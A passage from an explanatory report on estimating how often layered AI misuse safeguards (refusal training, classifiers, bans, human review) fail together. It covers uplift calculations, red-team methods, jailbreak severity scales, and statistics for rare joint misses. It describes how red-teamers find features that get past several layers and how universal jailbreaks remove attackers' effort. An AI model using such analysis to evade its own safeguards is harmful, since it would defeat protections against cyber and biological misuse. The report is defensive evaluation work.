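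The following numbers are invented to show the calculation. In this example, safeguards stretch four weeks of assisted work to ten, and ten weeks to 30:

| Time the attacker will spend | Share of attempts | Success with no assistant | Success with unguarded assistant | Success with guarded assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 50% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 10 weeks | 40% | 0.1% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 30 weeks | 10% | 1% | 5% | 2% |
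| All attempts | 100% | 0.14% | 1.55% | 0.40% |

The uplift is the risk with the assistant minus the risk without it. With 100 attempts a year and $1 billion of damage per success, the unguarded assistant adds $1.41 billion of expected harm a year, and the guarded one adds $260 million. The developer would compare the second figure with its threshold. (The paper's printed formula for the risk with no assistant uses the success curve for the unguarded one. This looks like a misprint, because it would make the uplift negative whenever safeguards cost attackers time.)

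### Measured and judged inputs

Only some of these inputs come from testing safeguards:

| Input | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Time needed to evade the safeguards | Measured by the red team, then extrapolated |
| Time lost to bans | Measured by a second red team, adjusted by experts |
| Success with the unguarded assistant, and requests per day | Judged by experts from capability tests |
| Number of attempts, patience of attackers, success without AI, damage | Judged by experts |
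| Whether the test requests match what attackers need | Judged by experts |

The inputs set by judgment can change the result as much as the measured ones. If 30% of attackers were willing to spend 30 weeks, instead of 10%, and 30% were willing to spend only four weeks, instead of 50%, the guarded assistant's uplift would rise by about three quarters, to $460 million, with no change in the red team's results.

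Refusal training, the classifiers and patching all run during the red-team exercise, so the measured curve already includes the dependence between these main layers, as in a bounty. The count of would-be bans comes from the same exercise, so the curve also reflects how few bans a jailbreak triggers when the classifiers miss it.

If a developer estimates the time attackers lose to bans separately and adds it to the total, the estimate misses some of the dependence between safeguards. Suppose half of attackers need ten hours to find a jailbreak and half need 200, replacing banned accounts takes the same two amounts of time, and nobody will spend more than 50 hours in total. A quarter of attackers are fast at both tasks and get through if the two skills are unrelated, but half get through if the same people are fast at both. A developer who adds the average ban time of 105 hours to every attacker's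 total would wrongly conclude that nobody gets through, because every total would exceed 50 hours.

Clymer and colleagues also assume that attempts are independent. Calculating expected harm doesn't strictly require this, because the expected number of successes is the sum of each attempt's probability of success, even if the attempts are related. But one attacker's discovery can change those probabilities for everyone else. A published universal jailbreak immediately removes most of the time other attackers would need to evade the safeguards, so a year in which one is published could be far worse than average.

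They simulate this case with attackers who start at random times and safeguards that stop working completely on a chosen day. With their illustrative settings, risk takes three months to pass the threshold, because novices need a long time to finish their projects. A developer that kept a promise to fix the problem or restrict access within one month would therefore act in time.

That argument is much weaker for harms that take days, and Clymer and colleagues leave such threats to future work. It is also weaker where an attacker needs only a few answers or can choose among many routes to harm, since a fixed set of requests may not cover them. Cyberattacks often have both features. Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a toy with highly uncertain parameters. They say that some of its assumptions are false, but that a developer can make all of them conservative.

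The test also needs a different patching schedule from deployment. A red-teamer with a universal jailbreak could get through every request in an afternoon, while a real novice might benefit from only three answers a day. So although the developer patches every 24 hours in deployment, in the test it patches after every three fulfilled requests or after 24 hours, whichever comes first.

### Forecasting failures too rare to test

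A test of 1,000 requests may produce no failures, but the deployed model will face millions of requests and may fail on some of them. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict those failures from the small test. Their method starts from the fact that a model can give different answers to the same prompt. A prompt that the model refuses in the test may still get a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries. They call that chance the prompt's elicitation probability.

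If prompt *i* has elicitation probability *p<sub>i</sub>*, the chance of at least one harmful answer to *n* prompts is:

1 − (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>) … (1 − *p<sub>n</sub>*)

This is the repeated-attempt formula with a different probability for each prompt. The most dangerous prompts often contribute most of the risk, but a small test usually won't include them.

Jones and colleagues estimate the probabilities for the worst prompts in a larger set from a pattern among the highest probabilities in the test. Suppose the threshold for the most dangerous 1% of prompts is a probability of 10<sup>−6</sup>, and the threshold for the most dangerous 0.1% is 10<sup>−4</sup>. The exponent shrinks in size by a third, from −6 to −4. They assume that it shrinks by a third again each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, to about −2.7 and then −1.8. The worst prompt in 10,000 would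 then have a probability of about 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%. In practice, they apply a logarithmic transformation to the ten highest values and fit a line to them.

They tested this on older Claude models with machine-written requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Forecasts of the chance of at least one harmful answer were less accurate. With 1,000 test prompts, they were off by a factor of about 20 on average, compared with about 300 for a simpler statistical method.

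Most of these experiments measured the probability that a model would produce one specific harmful sentence, because this can be calculated without generating many answers. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues generated answers and checked them for a keyword that indicated harmful content. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether at least one prompt would work more than half the time.

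Adaptive attackers remain a problem for this method. It assumes that the deployed model will face the same kind of prompts as the test, only more of them. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adjust to the model or changes in what people ask. Their largest forecasts covered only a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts, because checking anything larger would have cost too much.

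A developer could in principle apply the method to a whole stack by measuring how often each prompt gets a harmful answer past every layer. These measurements would already reflect any dependence between layers. But if a classifier always blocks a prompt, that prompt's probability of getting a harmful answer through is exactly zero, so the test may contain too few non-zero values to show any pattern. The method is probably better suited to the model's own refusals, or to monitoring after release, where Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest probability seen so far as an early warning.

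### Risk models and their ranges

Several groups have tried to estimate the harm directly. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of cyberattacks, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. They followed the six-step procedure in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attacks each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per success.

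The chance of success is itself a product over the steps of an attack. Murray and colleagues asked experts for the probability of each step given that the previous one had succeeded, so they don't assume that the steps are independent. This is the same approach as measuring a layer only on attacks that got past the earlier layers, and the product is exact if an attacker can reach a step only by passing all the earlier ones.

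*Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (2025) predicts a success probability for each step of a model's instructions for building a bioweapon, multiplies the probabilities, and weights the result by expected casualties. Multiplying treats the steps as independent, so the estimated overall chance of success could be badly wrong if one skill or one early mistake affects several of them.

In seven of the nine cyber scenarios, AI at the level of late 2025 raised the expected yearly losses. The other two showed a decrease, but that may be partly an artefact of how the inputs were estimated. Nine human experts estimated the inputs for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms, and a language model simulating five experts estimated the rest. For some inputs, the model gave a narrower range than the baseline, without the baseline's long tail of severe outcomes.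 This lowered the average even where the model predicted almost no change.

The ransomware scenario, which both groups estimated, shows how large the uncertainty is. The human experts estimated an increase in total risk that was in places more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. The humans' average was above the 75th percentile of their own distribution, so a few extreme possibilities determined it. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Their models give attackers unrestricted access to the AI, so they estimate the harm that safeguards would have to prevent, not the harm that remains with safeguards in place.

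Biology has published ranges. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated the risk that an individual or very small group causes an epidemic, if AI taught laboratory skills to many more people and helped them plan. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate forecasts) then gave their own estimates. All the figures below are for AI without further safeguards, with 90% ranges in brackets:

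| Estimate | Without the AI help | With the AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti, yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Reviewers, yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |
| Righetti, expected deaths per year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |
| Reviewers, expected deaths per year | 2,000 (100 to 68,000) | 8,000 (550 to 250,000) |

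An elevenfold error in a joint miss rate matters even though Righetti's upper figure for deaths with AI help is about 250 times the lower one. Uncertainty about how many terrorists exist or how deadly an epidemic would be affects the estimates both with and without safeguards, but the effectiveness of the safeguards determines the difference between those estimates. If safeguards removed 99% of Righetti's increase of 12,000 expected deaths a year, 120 would remain, compared with 1,200 if they removed 90%.

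Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked experts for such a comparison in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the median of 46 experts put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The median estimate rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and fell to 0.4% if safeguards were also in place.

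The experts therefore expected the measures to remove about 90% of the increase. But the 0.4% can't be credited to the AI developer's layers alone, because the measures included a legal duty on synthetic DNA companies to screen their customers and orders, as well as protection against jailbreaks and a ban on releasing the models' weights. The 0.4% is also a forecast about safeguards in general and isn't based on a measured miss rate.

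Later evidence suggests caution about expert judgement of uplift. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters about a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecast was that 12% would complete the three core tasks with the internet alone and 27% with language models as well. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, a difference that could easily be chance. The trial used models from summer 2025, so it is weak evidence about 2026 models.

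After seeing the results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the yearly risk of a major human-caused outbreak only from 0.3% to 0.2%. Before they saw the results, the middle half of their estimates ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference. Their estimates were closer together in the second survey, but by then they had also seen one another's forecasts. Parry and colleagues interpret this as growing consensus, which does not necessarily mean greater accuracy.

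### Grading a known jailbreak

A developer also has to decide how seriously to treat a known jailbreak. Under Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, assessors add up the jailbreak's scores for capability gain, breadth, ease of weaponisation and discoverability to place it at one of five levels: None, Low, Medium, High or Critical.

A technique with no capability gain gets the lowest level whatever its other scores. Otherwise, its total score sets the minimum level, and assessors can assign a higher one, for instance if no fix is likely soon.

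The scale accounts for layers failing together only through its rule that linked findings may raise the level. Suppose one technique gets past the model's refusals but the classifiers stop it, and another gets past the classifiers but the model refuses. Each might score low alone, yet an attacker who could combine them would have a working attack. The rule lets assessors raise the level for such a pair, but it includes no method for estimating how likely anyone is to combine the two.

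The levels aren't probabilities, so a High rating doesn't mean that a technique works in some fixed share of attempts or that an attacker will find it within a year. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the last but doesn't set the multiple, so nobody can convert a level into expected damage. A technique that is easy to find but gives little help can also get the same total as one that is hard to find and gives a lot, though the expected harm could be very different.

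In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak's level changes while the model's behaviour stays the same. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software, would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find it. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so the same jailbreak would get the lowest level. That makes sense for a measure of uplift, but the safeguard's miss rate would be the same on both dates.

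### Deciding what is sufficient

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps for developers: stating what their safeguards must achieve and against whom, describing the safeguards, gathering evidence that they work, planning regular reassessments, and deciding whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. The institute also wants outside parties to gather or assess some of the evidence.

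These steps don't require a joint miss rate. The evidence can come from red-teaming all the safeguards together or from testing individual components, but component tests alone would leave the dependence between layers unknown. The institute's example requirement is that safeguards "must prevent users from being able to" carry out malicious cyberattacks with the model. No stack with a miss rate above zero literally meets this requirement, so a developer would have to set a tolerable rate or amount of harm before judging whether its safeguards are sufficient. The safety case by Clymer and colleagues includes such a threshold but leaves each developer to choose its value.

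GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* says there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective or to compare them across models. It recommends that companies report performance on shared benchmarks, broken down by category of biological risk, along with false-positive rates on harmless prompts. Published figures are hard to combine partly because each layer's rate comes from a different set of requests, and shared benchmarks would fix that. To reveal joint failures, companies would also have to report which requests got past every layer, or at least how many did.

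## Requirements for a credible combined estimate

A developer could estimate the joint miss rate of its safeguards by combining methods that researchers have mostly used one at a time. The procedure would have eight steps:

1. Define the harmful event and the attacker. The attacker might be a novice with $30,000, and the event might be getting answers to most of a fixed list of forbidden questions, each at least half as detailed as the unguarded model's. The definition should also settle whether a referral to a human reviewer counts as a catch.
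2. Fix the version and settings of every layer, including its thresholds, the order in which the layers run and the type of account.
3. Run every layer on the same inputs and record each verdict, along with the answer the model gives without safeguards.
4. Have skilled attackers try to defeat the assembled system, using more than one method.
5. Switch off one layer at a time and repeat the attacks.
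6. List the causes that could defeat several layers at once, such as a shared base model, training data, policy definitions, infrastructure or staff.
7. Report an upper bound on the joint miss rate, with the number of tests and the hours the attackers spent.
8. Repeat the tests after every change to a layer.

### Controlling the test

A tester who requests a particular version of a model may not get it, as Yang found with the Opus judge in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*. In 36 of the 50 affected batches, the only sign of the mismatch was the field that recorded which model answered each call. A developer controls the version of its own model, but an outside tester using the public service needs this record.

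A threshold also means little unless the developer reports what traffic was used to set it. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed set several layers to block 1% of a collection of general instructions. At that setting, the probe midway through the network blocked 26% of the harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones.

The test has to record every layer's verdict on the same inputs, even when another layer has already blocked the request. Ordinary logs can't provide this. If the input classifier blocks a request, the request never reaches the model, so nobody learns whether the model would have refused it.

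The test inputs should contain only what a layer would receive in use. Yang hid the written descriptions of the test cases from the judges because the descriptions for 126 of the 560 dangerous actions contained a word that revealed the threat.

Joint misses are rare, so even a low rate of grading errors can produce more false joint misses than real ones. Suppose three of 3,000 requests get past every layer, and the grader wrongly counts 1% of the failed attacks as successes. The results would show about 33 joint misses, about 30 of them false. A person should therefore check each apparent joint miss.

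Graders can also miss successful attacks. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that their automatic grader refused to judge 240 of 8,003 responses, and a second grader judged 167 of those to be harmful. Counting the refusals as safe would have understated the attack's success rate by seven to nine percentage points for most of the safeguards. The first grader changed its verdict on 4.7% of repeated judgements, so borderline cases need to be judged several times.

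### A two-layer example

Suppose a developer runs layers A and B on the same 3,000 harmful requests, and either layer can block a request alone:

| | B catches | B misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A catches | 2,610 | 90 | 2,700 |
| A misses | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| Total | 2,850 | 150 | 3,000 |

A misses 10% of the requests and B misses 5%. A and B both miss the same 60 requests, or 2.0%, which is four times the 15 requests (0.5%) expected from multiplying their miss rates. The 95% interval for the joint miss rate runs from about 1.5% to 2.6%, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference. B misses 20% of the requests that A misses, but only 3.3% of those that A catches.

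The interval assumes 3,000 independent requests, but test sets often contain many versions of the same request. Suppose the developer wrote 100 requests and reworded each 30 times, and that results for rewordings of the same request have a correlation of 0.2. The 3,000 tests then carry about as much information as 440 independent ones, and the interval widens to about 1.0% to 3.8%. Real clustering may be stronger. In the model that Alotaibi and Ahmed fitted to their attacks on Vicuna, the choice of harmful goal accounted for 69% of the variation in whether an attempt succeeded.

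Next, red-teamers attack A and B together. They study the 60 joint misses, find a feature many of them share, and build it into 200 new harmful requests. If 120 of these get past both layers, the joint miss rate for attackers who know about the feature is 60%, with an interval of about 53% to 67%.

The 2.0% figure is still correct for the original mix of requests, but it doesn't apply to an attacker who has learned which requests work. Running 300,000 requests from the original mix would only have given a narrower interval around 2.0%.

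Real attackers don't start with a list of joint misses, so the developer also needs to know how hard the feature is to find. Suppose 20 red-teamers each work for 40 hours without seeing the list, and three find the feature. The estimated chance that such an attacker succeeds within 40 hours is 15%, with an interval of 3% to 38%. The interval is wide because the sample is 20 attackers instead of 3,000 requests.

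### Switching layers off

The table of verdicts gives a first estimate of what each layer contributes. With both layers on, 2% of the requests get through, compared with 5% without A and 10% without B. Yang made a similar comparison by taking each of the four possible sets of three judges and adding either the rules or the remaining judge. With referrals counted as misses, the rules caught 86 dangerous actions that the judges had missed, summed over the four sets, while the remaining judge caught 22.

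Testers still need to repeat the attacks with each layer off, because attackers will adapt to whatever layers remain. This might even reveal a layer that makes the model less safe. Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 53 of 100 prompts optimised against the layer that runs altered copies of a prompt when that layer was on, and to 42 when it was off. The difference could be due to chance, but a developer would want to investigate it.

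Removing one layer at a time can also mislead. If two classifiers catch exactly the same attacks, switching off either one changes nothing, and a developer might conclude that it needs neither. The developer should therefore also switch off groups of layers that might catch the same attacks.

A developer can test for some shared causes directly:

| Shared cause | Possible test |
|---|---|
| Base model | Rebuild one layer on a different base model and see whether joint misses fall |
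| Training data | Use languages and topics that are missing from every layer's training examples |
| Policy definitions | Ask outside experts to label requests without seeing the developer's policy, then look for harmful requests that the policy permits |
| Infrastructure | Take a shared service offline in a test copy and see which layers stop working |
| Staff | Have people outside the team repeat its decisions about labels, thresholds and bans |

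These tests measure the effect of a shared cause, but not how often it arises. Suppose an outage disables every classifier for one day a year while the model keeps answering. About 0.27% of the year's requests then arrive with no classifier running, which is more than a joint miss rate of 0.1% measured on a normal day. An attacker who notices the outage could send all their requests that day. The developer could remove this risk by making the model stop answering whenever a classifier fails to respond.

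### When nothing gets past every layer

If no test request gets past every layer, the rule of three gives the number of tests the developer needs to bound the combined failure rate. At 95% confidence, about 3,000 independent tests support an upper bound of 0.1%, and about 30,000 support 0.01%. If one request gets past every layer, the 0.1% bound requires about 4,700 tests.

A developer can reduce the work for an expensive layer, such as human review, by testing it only on the requests that the other layers miss. Suppose a classifier misses 300 of 30,000 harmful requests and reviewers catch all 300. The upper bound on the joint miss rate is about 0.01%, the same as if the reviewers had read all 30,000 requests and caught everything the classifier missed. The developer still needs 30,000 suitable requests, and obtaining them may be harder than reviewing the misses.

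### Capture-recapture

In a test, the developer knows how many requests are harmful because it chose them, but nobody knows that number for real traffic. Capture-recapture estimates it from the overlap between the requests that two detectors flag.

Ecologists use the method to count animals. Suppose they catch 100 fish in a lake, mark them and release them, and then catch another 100, of which 20 have marks. If the second catch is typical, a fifth of all the fish in the lake have marks, so there are about 500. For two detectors, the formula is:

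estimated total = (caught by A × caught by B) / caught by both

We can test the method on the two-layer example by setting aside the known total of 3,000 harmful requests. A caught 2,700, B caught 2,850, and both caught 2,610, so the estimated total is about 2,948. Together the two layers caught 2,940 different requests, which leaves an estimated eight that both missed, compared with the true number of 60.

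The estimate is too low because the method assumes that the detectors work independently. B caught 97% of the requests that A caught, so the method applies the same rate to the requests that A missed, but B caught only 80% of those. Whenever two detectors tend to catch the same cases, their overlap is larger than independence would produce, and the larger overlap lowers the capture-recapture estimate of how many cases both missed.

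Safeguard failures will probably be positively dependent, because a request that is hard for one detector to catch tends to be hard for others. With two detectors, the extreme case is a request that neither can catch. Adding 500 such requests to the traffic would not change the estimate.

With three detectors, an analyst can allow for dependence between each pair, but must still make an assumption about how all three fail together. The resulting estimate of missed requests is more useful as a minimum. If positive dependence is likely and the estimate is already unacceptable, the true number is probably even higher. A random sample of unflagged traffic, like the one OpenAI takes, can reveal some of the requests that all the detectors missed.

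### The limits of reliability testing

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argued that no available method could show that complex software met the most demanding safety requirements, such as the usual one for civil aircraft of fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. They calculated that an observer who starts with no view about a program's failure rate, and then sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing, should give it an even chance of failing within the next 1,000. The observer would need to see a billion hours without a failure to give the program an even chance of surviving another billion.

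The 1,000-hour bounty on Fable 5 found no universal jailbreak. For this result, the same calculation gives an even chance that another 1,000 hours of similar testing would find one. An observer could put the chance lower, but only with good reasons from outside the bounty to expect strong safeguards.

A good record with earlier products is only weak evidence that the next one will be reliable. If a development method has succeeded in all *n* previous projects, an observer who started with no view should put the chance of another success at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After four successes, that is 83%. The formula also assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, which is doubtful for a model with new capabilities.

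Finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. In one command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, after 40 failures the total testing time was 22 times the average time between failures at that point. After 130 failures, it was about 70 times. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A fault that rare hardly matters in ordinary software, but an attacker who found one in a safeguard could trigger it every day.

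A fix can also introduce a new fault, and the only way to regain confidence is to test again. In Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*, Nancy Wang, chief technology officer of the password company 1Password, proposes that every model update, prompt change or agent reconfiguration automatically trigger a prepared set of attacks. These attacks would catch an old weakness that returns, but finding a new one requires attackers who can change their approach.

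A precise miss rate can be meaningless if it is uncertain whether the tests resemble real attacks. Littlewood and Strigini suggest estimating the chance that an assumption holds and, to be conservative, assuming that the system always fails when the assumption is false. Suppose the joint miss rate is at most 0.1% if the test requests resemble real attacks, and an assessor is 95% confident that they do. The conservative estimate of the miss rate is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 5.1%. Ten times as many tests could lower the 0.1% to 0.01%, but the conservative estimate would only fall to 5.0%, so the developer would gain far more from better evidence about what attackers do.

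According to Littlewood and Strigini, British nuclear guidelines of the time never allowed an assessor to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so plants also needed separate safety mechanisms. By contrast, a developer that multiplied the miss rates of three layers, each 1%, would claim one failure in a million.

### Vassilev's proof

A different objection is that no finite set of guardrails can resist every hostile prompt, however much testing it has passed. Vassilev (2026), who works at NIST, the US government's standards institute, argues this in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*. The argument builds on the logician Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that a finite set of mathematical rules can't prove every true mathematical statement.

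Vassilev considers statements of the form "every program that outputs the prompt *x* is longer than *n*". There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because anyone can lengthen one by adding harmless text. Only finitely many programs have length *n* or less, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement must be true of some forbidden prompts.

Suppose a checker could verify such a statement. A program could then search through every forbidden prompt and every possible proof until the checker accepted a proof, and output the corresponding prompt. This program has to contain the number *n*, but writing *n* takes only about log<sub>2</sub> *n* bits, so for large *n* the whole program is shorter than *n* bits. It would therefore output a prompt that, according to the checker, no program that short can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can't verify any of these statements,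 even though some are true.

Vassilev's proof doesn't establish his conclusion that some hostile prompts will evade any policy. The statement that the checker can't verify is about the length of the programs that output a prompt, not whether the prompt is harmful. A filter can block a prompt without any information about those programs, and a filter that blocked every prompt would stop all the hostile ones, though it would be useless. Vassilev also defines the forbidden prompts as ones that the policy blocks. The conclusion is still plausible for any useful system, but the better evidence is that the UK's AI Security Institute has broken every system it tested.

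Even if the conclusion is right, it rules out only perfect security. It gives no failure rate, so it would apply equally to a system that fails on half of hostile prompts and one that fails on one in a billion. Vassilev also points out that the proof doesn't show attackers how to construct a prompt that works.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, proves a related result about programs written by AI agents. No rulebook whose approvals rest on checkable evidence can approve every safe program without also approving an unsafe one. Judging whether a program is safe can require settling an unsolved mathematical problem. For example, a program that searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action if it finds one, is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true.

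A gatekeeper can avoid this problem by refusing any program it cannot certify, though it will then refuse some safe ones. Pérez-Acle says the theorems describe the worst case and give no probability of harm. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, the difficulty was "adversarial rather than typical". Neither this result nor Vassilev's argument is a reason to stop measuring, but both are reasons to test with adaptive attackers.

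### Bounds, comparisons and attack costs

Given these objections, a developer can't credibly claim that a system's failure rate is zero or extremely small, but it can make more modest claims. In the two-layer example, the developer could say that at most about 2.6% of requests like those in its test would get past both layers, and add that a known attack succeeds 60% of the time.

A modest bound can be enough if safety doesn't depend on very high reliability. Littlewood and Strigini recommend designing the system around a computer so that its software doesn't have to be almost perfect. An AI developer could do this by reserving the most dangerous capabilities for vetted users, so that each failure with other users does less harm.

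Showing that one stack is better than another takes less evidence than estimating the absolute miss rate of either. Suppose the developer improves layer B and reruns the same 3,000 requests. The new stack catches 30 requests that the old stack missed but misses five that the old stack caught. If the two stacks were equally good, a split this uneven would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 tries. The developer can then say that the new stack is better on these requests, provided that it didn't train the new layer on them. The comparison doesn't show whether either stack is good enough.

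The case for using different kinds of layers also rests on a comparison. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini see clear evidence that using differently designed versions of a program brings some gain in reliability over a single version. A developer can act on that evidence without claiming that its layers fail independently.

Vassilev proposes that finding a new exploit should cost more than attackers can afford. To reach this target, developers would need red teams that constantly look for new attacks, continual updates, and plans to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. Unlike a miss rate per request, this target accounts for attackers who keep trying.

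Cost targets are expensive to verify. To be 95% confident that a universal jailbreak costs more than $100,000 to find on average, testers would have to spend about $300,000 without finding one. The result would apply only to the methods tried, as in FAR.AI's search, and would go out of date as attackers' tools became cheaper.

Attackers can also share the cost. If one person spends $100,000 on a jailbreak and 1,000 people use it, the cost is $100 each. The developer therefore has to compare its target with the budget of the richest attacker likely to find a jailbreak, and to patch published jailbreaks quickly.

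### Who runs the tests and what they publish

The developer has to take part in the testing because only it can switch off its layers or record the verdict of a layer that would normally never see a request. But it has an interest in a good result and may have built its safeguards around the test cases. Similarly, for one collection in Yang's study, a team connected with the rule-based software wrote 630 test cases. Whenever a case exposed a missing rule, the team added the rule and kept the case, so the rules' low miss rate on that collection is a poor guide to how they would do on unfamiliar actions.

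It would be better for an outside group to write the test cases and keep them secret until the developer has frozen the versions of its layers. The developer would then run the tests while the group watched and counted the joint misses itself.

Outside testers should also attack the assembled system. FAR.AI, SecureBio and the UK's AI Security Institute have all tested frontier models. Government institutes may be best placed to handle material about weapons. Outside testers need the right to publish their totals whatever the result, a right that participants in OpenAI's biology bounties don't have.

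The developer could safely publish its definition of harm, the test dates, the number of requests, the number that got past every layer, the false-positive rate and the hours attackers spent. It should withhold the prompts and any working technique. Results for individual topics, or with particular layers switched off, are riskier to publish than the totals because they could show an attacker where to concentrate. An outside assessor could examine those results in confidence and check that the published totals match them.
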